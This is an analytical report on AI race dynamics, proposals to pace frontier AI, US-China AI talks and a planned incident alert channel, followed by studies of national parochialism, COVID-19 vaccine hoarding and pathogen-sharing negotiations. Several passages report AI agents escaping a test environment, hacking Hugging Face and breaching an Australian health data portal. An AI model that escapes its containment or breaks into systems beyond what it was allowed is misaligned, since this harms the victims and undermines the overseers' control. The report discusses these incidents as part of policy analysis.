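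They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the rival does. But with the final payoffs, a state still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore favour racing, provided that the state's own choice did not affect the rival's.

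Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would. Suppose the rival is 80 per cent likely to hold back if the state does. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average, and racing is worth more only if the rival would still be more than 70 per cent likely to hold back when the state races. These percentages are only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended the payoffs only to rank the outcomes, but they show why it matters how far one country's race would provoke another's. The argument fails if China would race in any case, and the two researchers take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

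### Could a pause serve each state's interest?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state gets 1 if it wins safely. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, which is zero when the winner takes everything. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a win by a racing state carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

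Their formulas give two limits for evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and a small advantage in speed matters a lot. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, and each pauses, even if the other races, if *C* is above about 8.9. Between these limits, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the state behind it races to catch up.

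These limits compare catastrophe with the value of winning, while Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs compare yearly risk with lost growth. But both models have a wide middle range in which each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government that feared catastrophe might not pause, but it would have a reason to seek assurance that its rival would pause too.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is rising, citing opinion polls, the 2023 international AI safety summit in Britain and the government safety institutes that followed. But the choice depends on what leaders believe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended. The model also rests on assumptions that favor pausing, namely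 that a pause removes all the risk and that a state that pauses can still win.

Dung is an author of all three of these works against racing, and two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The works' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be, though this does not make their reasoning wrong.

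### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks, and bomb a data centre only as a last resort.

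The proposal assumes that each government sees a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival might use it to dominate others or might lose control of it. It also assumes that sabotage costs less than racing and is more likely to work. The threat of sabotage can deter a state even if the sabotage might fail. In the first column of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, a state gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. If sabotage would leave it with 0, a chance of successful sabotage above 25 per cent makes racing alone worse than both holding back.

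This would not require the rivals to trust each other or sign a treaty. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build dangerous systems without large data centres, which are the easiest targets. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks, attackers would have only missiles left. A government might also attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was hiding an advanced project.

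This could create a security dilemma. A country might strengthen its data centres against ordinary spies and criminals, but this would also make it harder for a rival to stop a dangerous project there. The rival might see the added security as a threat, as it would a missile shield.

It is also unclear whether either great power would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. They add that either might take the risk if it believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. The threat might therefore fail to deter the early stages of a project and become credible only when the danger of war was greatest. A race could also lead to nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not say whether the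 race or the threat was more likely to cause one.

### Who is racing

The case for racing is strongest if China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that China did not yet appear to be doing so, at least in public. They saw neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story that China was in such a race came almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. A government might want to hide such a programme, so its public behaviour is limited evidence. But if China is not racing, an American race could provoke it to start.

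American policy has been mixed. President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration has cited competition as a reason not to regulate. But it has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which suggests it is not trying to stay ahead at any cost.

There is much less doubt that companies are racing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described a few lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic in the lead. Anthropic was then preparing to go public. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the most advanced AI. If so, each one's closest rival was another American company. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety in response to its closest rival.

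### Companies that want to slow down

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and so advance too fast for people to control. According to the statement, each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The statement later reached 1,386 signatures.

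The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

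In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He had previously thought that a slowdown made little sense, because early models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He warned that commercial competition could cause a race to the bottom, and proposed three steps:

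1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The second step includes the limits on pace, and Amodei said it would need the whole industry and, in some cases, government support to overcome legal obstacles. This fits the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that would gain from slowing down only if its rivals did too would offer to reveal its progress, but would not slow down first.

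In their reactions to the essay, the heads of competing companies appeared more willing to slow down than the US and Chinese governments, which seems to count against the idea that companies press each other harder than states do. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

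Executives under strong competitive pressure would be especially glad of a rule that bound them all, so their willingness does not show that the commercial pressure is weak. Karpf thought that Amodei's concern might be genuine but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Other critics warned that government limits could protect the leading companies from new competitors, which may have given the executives a selfish reason to support the plan. A wish to preserve Anthropic's lead would not explain the support of Altman, who runs its main rival, although both companies might benefit if smaller ones could not catch up.

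The US government, unlike any single company, could make every American developer slow down together, so a race among American companies is easier to stop than a race between states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. By then, a White House accord had endorsed another part of Amodei's plan, evaluators inside companies.

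Fear of China makes Washington less willing to impose such limits. Amodei himself would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft. These measures might preserve the lead that allows the United States to slow down without being overtaken, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate on the third step.

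Companies also contribute to that fear. Rendall and colleagues wrote that the technology industry did much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China. OpenAI, for example, argued that restrictions on its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in that race. Commercial competition can therefore strengthen the international rivalry that governments cite as a reason not to restrain companies.

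The United States could still slow its own companies without an agreement with China, provided the delay was no longer than its lead. If that lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain, delaying that long would require China to cooperate or the United States to accept falling behind.

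## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious AI accidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments is a treaty, and none requires the two countries to slow AI development together or limits how powerful an AI system either may build.

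### From Bletchley to Beijing

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The signatories, 28 countries and the EU, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on the risks. The declaration was not binding and set up no way to check what the signatories did afterwards.

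American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a mismatch in what they wanted. China seemed to treat the talks as one part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Foreign Ministry officials led the Chinese delegation instead of technical experts, and the meeting made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*

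In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments probably gave up little by making this pledge, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The pledge is also hard to verify, because inspectors who examined the software in a nuclear command system would learn secrets useful to an attacker.

Little followed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, The Standard reported. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. But the two sides signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced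 nothing. Round two*.

### The agreements of September and November 2026

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Their meeting included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

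Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. When it ended, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House named the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

Progress after that was slow, or at least not made public. On 10 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). The same day, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

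Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

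The agreement on human control would cover much more than the nuclear pledge, but it is vaguer. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike.

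Trump's remarks that week were hard to reconcile. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November, he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The dialogue promised for November may not have taken place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November, but by 5 December neither appears to have announced that they met or what they decided. They may have postponed it or held it privately. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December.

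### How an incident channel would have to work

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the United States had attacked them. A quick warning could have kept them from retaliating for an accident.

That warning would have to start with the developer. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents to them. Without that requirement, even an ally can be slow to learn of an incident. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's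 Medicare breach* (2026).

Existing rules cover part of this. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Fifteen days would be far too slow for a hotline. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within an hour if they affect critical infrastructure. But dangerous behavior by an AI model inside a laboratory might not count as one.

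The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold like Triolo's would give earlier warning but might produce so many alerts that officials stopped paying attention. If governments waited for serious harm, the warning might come too late to prevent it.

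Unofficial contacts have made it somewhat easier to agree on a definition. Researchers at Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing produced a shared glossary of AI terms, and such work grew even as official cooperation broke down, according to China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

Each side also needs staff who understand the technology and have the authority to answer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) found that several American agencies have relevant skills, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or negotiating with China about their risks. It described a similar problem in China. This obstacle would remain even if the two governments trusted each other.

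Earlier hotlines have failed because nobody answered. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

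The last requirement is a way to warn the other side without revealing secrets. Suppose a warning would benefit the United States by 4, because China would be less likely to retaliate, and China by 6. If the United States subtracts half of China's gain from its own, the net value is 4 − 3 = 1, so the United States would send the warning. But if the warning also revealed technical secrets worth another 3 to China, the net value would fall to 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and the United States would stay silent.

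Saying too little is also a problem, because a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident, and the other side would want enough evidence to tell the difference. The two governments could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts that an alert must contain, such as which systems the AI had entered and how to block it.

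| What the channel needs | What existed by early December 2026 | What the governments had not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | Partial rules in California and China | A duty on all leading developers in both countries to report dangerous AI behaviour promptly |
| A threshold | Suggestions from experts and a shared glossary | An agreed list of incidents that require an alert |
| Staff | Agencies with some of the skills, and senior officials leading the talks | Named contacts who can act at any hour |
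| Protection of secrets | Nothing public | Rules on what an alert must contain and who may see it |

The agreement to have a channel is the most complete part of what the United States and China have agreed on AI. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

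### What limits the talks

China has objected to safety measures that could stop it from catching up. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead, so China has a relative-gains reason to refuse even if it believes the danger is real. Many in China also suspect that such proposals use safety as an excuse for containment. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai described what amounts to a security dilemma, in which the harder each side seeks safety through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. American critics mentioned in a ChinaFile article are suspicious too, and expect China to use safety talks mainly to argue against export controls.

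A dispute over copying has added to the distrust. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, while China called the accusation groundless. Washington's main complaint is that copying helps a rival catch up, which is a concern about relative gains. Distillation resembles free riding in that the copier benefits from research someone else paid for, but American companies are trying to keep that benefit to themselves. The concern about relative gains could make American officials reluctant to share detailed methods for testing models, if they thought these would also help Chinese firms improve their own.

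Chip controls involve both relative gains and the security dilemma. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's argument that the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But that lead could make China feel less safe and encourage it to build up its own chip industry. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's department had helped to write the rule.

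Leaving chips out of the New York talks probably made it easier to agree on a channel, but it also excluded a concession that might have persuaded China to accept more demanding safety rules. The separation may not last, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations and either side could suspend it over a trade dispute. China did something similar in 2022, when it suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

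Trump's refusal to share the American lead in AI is the clearest example of concern over relative gains. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may have been able to accept the incident channel at the same time because a warning about an accident need not give China any technology.

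Free riding explains little of this. A hotline is cheap and works only if both governments take part, so neither gains by waiting for the other to provide one. Free riding would matter more in a deal to slow AI development, which would require both countries to give up far more.

### Proposals that include other countries

China has also created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to promote joint work on development strategies, rules and technical standards. Xi repeated his proposal for it at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, and China launched it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members. By late November it had 37 members, most of them developing countries, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which has 26 signatories and aims to secure supply chains for AI and reduce dependence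 on China.

The Standard compared the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but also said that they bind their members loosely. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Australia signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and within days agreed to hold its own dialogue with China on AI safety. A Chinese-led organisation could help developing countries influence AI rules, but it cannot restrain the leading American companies without the US government's cooperation.

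The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would include both the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Its disclosure rules could help fill the gap in domestic reporting. But Trump's opposition to international regulation makes binding rules unlikely, and Barrett's work on treaties suggests that a compact will attract the most signatures if it requires little of its signatories.

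### Two readings of the record

Three years after the Bletchley summit, neither country had accepted a limit that would clearly set it back in the AI race. One interpretation is that their rivalry allows only hotlines and general promises. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that September's results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

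The other explanation is that fear of accidents led the two rivals to talk. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an alert system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. The timing partly supports this explanation. The Geneva talks produced little in 2024, when models were much weaker, while Bessent proposed the alert system about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Trump called for guardrails as he faced criticism over technology outages in the United States.

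However, the two governments had agreed in May, before that attack, to start a dialogue. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, may have encouraged them, but relations were also improving generally. They extended a trade truce in September, and in November their militaries held talks on crisis communications and on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a military memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Some AI talks might therefore have happened without frightening incidents.

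Both readings can be true, since fear can explain why the governments talk and concern about relative gains can explain what they leave out. A hotline requires too little of either government to show how much rivals can achieve. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026) proposes that the two countries next discuss rules on what developers must do before releasing a model. Such rules would be a harder test because they could delay the leading companies in both countries.

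## National loyalty: experiments, opinion surveys and vaccine hoarding

Concern about relative gains explains much of what the United States and China have left out of their AI agreements. The added effect of national loyalty is harder to identify, because a government that puts its own citizens first usually also has a material reason to do so. Experiments can separate loyalty from incentives by offering people the same payoffs whether their partner is a compatriot or a foreigner.

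### Giving to compatriots and foreigners

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma online. In each of 12 rounds, a player received 10 units of money and chose how many to give to a new partner, who received double that amount and faced the same choice. Some partners came from the player's own country and some from a named foreign country. Players did not know the nationality of the rest. Most players played for hypothetical money, but paying some of those in Brazil, India and Poland made no significant difference.

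Players gave more to compatriots than to other partners in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. Amounts between 0 and 10 cannot have a standard deviation much above 5, so compatriots received at most about 1 unit more than other partners. Players kept nearly 6 of their 10 units, so selfishness reduced cooperation far more than national preference did.

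Players gave more to compatriots than to foreigners, by 0.23 standard deviations in the United States, 0.32 in Russia and 0.38 in China. Romano and colleagues found no link between the size of this gap and a country's rule of law or religiosity. The gap was about the same whether or not players thought their choices would appear online under a pseudonym, so a wish to look good does not explain it. Players expected compatriots to give more, which may explain part of it. They seemed to be favouring compatriots rather than punishing foreigners, but they could hurt a partner only by giving little.

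People also differed widely from the average. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalysed the data and found that 48 per cent of players gave more to compatriots, 32 per cent gave more to everyone else and 20 per cent did not discriminate. Each player met only four partners of each kind, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. In a later experiment across 25 nations, psychologists at the University of Cologne found that people shared more with foreigners they thought were similar to themselves. Loyalty may therefore weaken gradually as others seem less similar, rather than stopping at the border.

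### Does feeling like a citizen of the world matter?

Nancy Buchan and colleagues ran a different game with about 200 adults in each of six countries: Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each player divided 10 tokens among three accounts. The local account benefited the player and three people nearby, and the world account benefited those four and eight people in two other countries.

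| Account | What the player gets back per token | What everyone gets in total per token |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | 1 |
| Local | 0.5 | 2 |
| World | 0.25 | 3 |

A selfish player would put everything in the personal account and end up with at least 10 tokens. If all 12 people put everything in the world account, each would get 30.

The first results, published in 2009, showed that people in more globalised countries tended to give more to the world account. With only six countries, globalisation is hard to separate from other differences, such as wealth. *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011) found that people who identified with the world as a whole gave more to the account, even after allowing for what they expected others to give.

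*Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) found that people who identified most strongly with the world gave it 1.77 tokens more than those who identified with it least, although the relationship was not significant in Russia. They also gave about 1.3 tokens more to local and national accounts, so their attachment to the world did not come at their country's expense. National identity had no significant relationship with giving to the world.

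None of this shows that a global identity makes people generous, because generous people may be more likely to describe themselves as close to the rest of humanity. The same problem applies to *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2023), a study of 11,163 people in six societies, including the United States and China. Participants who scored highly on a measure of global consciousness cooperated more and discriminated less against outsiders.

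In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025) came closer to testing causes by randomly assigning groups to different rules. Each group of six belonged to an invented region with two towns of three people. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep a coin or invest it. If at least four invested in the region, all six received 2 coins. In some groups, players could also invest in their own town, and if two did so, its three members received 2 coins each.

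Players invested in the region 68 per cent of the time without the town option and 45 per cent of the time with it, but kept their coins about as often in both cases. The town option had drawn money away from the region without making players more selfish. Increasing the regional reward from 2 coins to 2.5 raised regional investment back to 61 per cent. Players also identified more strongly with a group after it succeeded, which suggests that cooperation can create loyalty as well as result from it. But the towns were fictional and a coin was worth five pence, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily a better payoff could outweigh loyalty to a real nation.

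### Opinion surveys

In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, reported by Peter Andre and colleagues in 2024, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Interviewers also asked how many out of 100 other respondents in the same country would do so (the question is reproduced in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*), and the average guess was 43.

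This mistake is about compatriots, so distrust of foreigners does not explain it. It could still weaken cooperation, because someone who would pay if most others did might refuse if they wrongly believe the others will not, like a hunter in Jervis's stag hunt who leaves because he expects the others to. People could correct this belief without becoming less nationalistic.

People may be more generous in surveys than when they have to pay. Voters in Washington State rejected charges on carbon emissions in both 2016 and 2018. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, therefore tested more than 50,000 people with a choice that could cost them real money. They paired each participant with a stranger from the same country, and a climate charity received a donation if both paid to cooperate. Again, 69 per cent cooperated, though the share ranged from 28 to 92 per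 cent between countries. Most people will apparently give up something for a benefit that goes largely to foreigners, but the experiment did not test whether they would cooperate with a foreign partner.

Joakim Kulin and colleagues found in 2021 that Europeans with nationalist views were more likely to doubt climate change and to oppose higher taxes on fossil fuels. National loyalty might cause this, if people resent paying for a benefit that foreigners share. Nationalist parties in Europe also often attack climate policy, and their supporters may have adopted that position from them. Surveys taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

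### How governments divided the COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccine distribution is evidence of how governments act when lives are at stake. A dose of vaccine mainly protects the person who receives it, unlike a stable climate, which benefits everyone. A government that kept its doses was therefore choosing whom to protect more than it was free riding.

Governments paid companies to reserve doses before any vaccine had passed its trials. Suppose there were five vaccines, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working. A government that ordered enough of one for its whole population would have a 50 per cent chance of protecting it. Ordering enough of all five would raise the chance to 97 per cent, but on average the government would end up with two and a half times as much working vaccine as it needed. Large orders could therefore reflect caution rather than indifference to foreigners,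 but they still left less for everyone else. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated that by mid-November 2020, high-income countries with 14 per cent of the world's population had reserved just over half of the doses ordered in advance.

The World Health Organization (WHO) and two partner organisations set up COVAX to spread the risk more fairly. Countries would buy a range of vaccines together and use the first doses to cover 20 per cent of each country's population. But rich countries also made their own deals with manufacturers, and COVAX had to compete with them for supplies. Export controls then made the shortage worse. India, whose Serum Institute was a main supplier to COVAX, halted most exports in March 2021 as cases rose there, and did not resume shipments to COVAX until November. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but did not deliver its billionth until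 January 2022.

Rivalry explains little of the vaccine hoarding. In March 2021 Italy blocked the export of 250,000 doses to Australia, a friendly country. India had been giving vaccine to poor countries to win their goodwill, but it stopped supplying them while it faced a deadly wave of infections. Some countries in much less danger also put themselves first. *Nationalism in New Zealand Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that New Zealand bought more vaccine than its people needed and gave COVAX less than it had pledged. It donated doses to its Pacific neighbours only after deciding not to use them at home.

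Two groups of researchers estimated what the unequal distribution cost.

| Estimate | Imagined change | Fewer deaths in 2021 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Watson and colleagues, 2022 | Every country reaches WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its people by the end of the year. | About 600,000 | Countries short of vaccine could have obtained and used the extra doses. |
| Sam Moore and colleagues, 2022 | Countries share the available doses according to need. | 1.3 million | Poorer countries could have given the doses to people as quickly as they arrived. |

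Moore's estimate is the better measure of deaths from hoarding because it is based on redistributing existing doses. Watson's includes deaths from missing the target for any reason. Both may be too high, because some poor countries lacked refrigerators and health workers, and some people did not want the vaccine. Sharing would also have left many people in rich countries unprotected for longer. Moore and colleagues estimated that sharing could have prevented up to 3.8 million deaths if those countries had also kept restrictions in place.

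### How far priority for citizens reaches

A government has a good argument for protecting its own citizens first, because they pay its taxes, obey its laws and can vote it out. Taxpayers in some countries also bore much of the risk of developing the vaccines. In 2021 Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues accepted that a government may give its residents priority, but thought it should send further doses abroad once vaccination had brought deaths down to a level the country would normally tolerate, as in a bad flu season.

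The strength of a government's preference for its own citizens matters. Suppose that preventing one death takes 200 vaccinations among elderly people abroad or 10,000 among young adults at home. A government that vaccinates the young adults first treats a compatriot's life as worth at least 50 times a foreigner's. That is much harder to justify than vaccinating its own elderly people before equally vulnerable foreigners.

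Rich countries faced a similar choice from August 2021, when WHO asked them to delay booster doses so that poorer countries could give more people a first course. In November, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the world was giving six times as many boosters each day as low-income countries were giving initial doses.

National loyalty need not be the main reason governments hoard vaccines. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* suggests that governments may hoard medical supplies when they value domestic political rewards more than global welfare. A minister with no patriotic feeling might still keep vaccines at home because foreigners cannot vote in the country's elections. Many voters also wanted doses for themselves and their families out of self-interest rather than loyalty to the nation. Players in Romano and colleagues' game favoured compatriots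 only slightly, so elections may turn a mild preference among citizens into a much stronger preference in government policy.

### Why countries still cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to prevent a repeat of this. It will take effect 30 days after 60 countries ratify it, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

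Under the planned annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, during a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to about 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

Exchanging pathogen samples for vaccine doses is difficult because the sample has to be shared first. Suppose that a country loses 1 by sharing a sample, perhaps because others restrict travel from it, as many did after South Africa reported the Omicron variant in 2021. With the sample, vaccine-producing countries gain 10 if they keep all the doses and 7 if they hand some over, and the doses they hand over are worth 6 to the country that shared. That country can foresee that the producers will do better by keeping everything, so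 it withholds the sample and everyone gets 0. An honest exchange would have given the producers 7 and the sharing country 5. A contract with a penalty above 3 for keeping all the doses would solve the problem, because the producers would then do better by handing some over.

Much like the country in this example, Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu in 2007 after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led to a 2011 WHO framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts promising benefits in return for samples, so such contracts are possible for at least one disease.

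Developing countries want similar contracts in the new annex. Developed countries have resisted making companies and other users sign them, and some proposals would let users obtain data anonymously, according to *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* (Hindustan Times). Several European governments argue that compulsory terms could discourage research. Almost every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September 2026 talks raised the issue of contracts (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). Days earlier, the EU negotiator Americo Zampetti had warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, 2026).

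Governments also disagree about when a country must report a pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the campaign group Third World Network in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that many developed countries want countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Other countries want to assess the risk first, since a virus found in remote wildlife may pose no immediate threat to people. Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller outbreaks but would not promise vaccines or drugs at that stage. Ramakrishnan also reported that the two sides were moving closer on several points.

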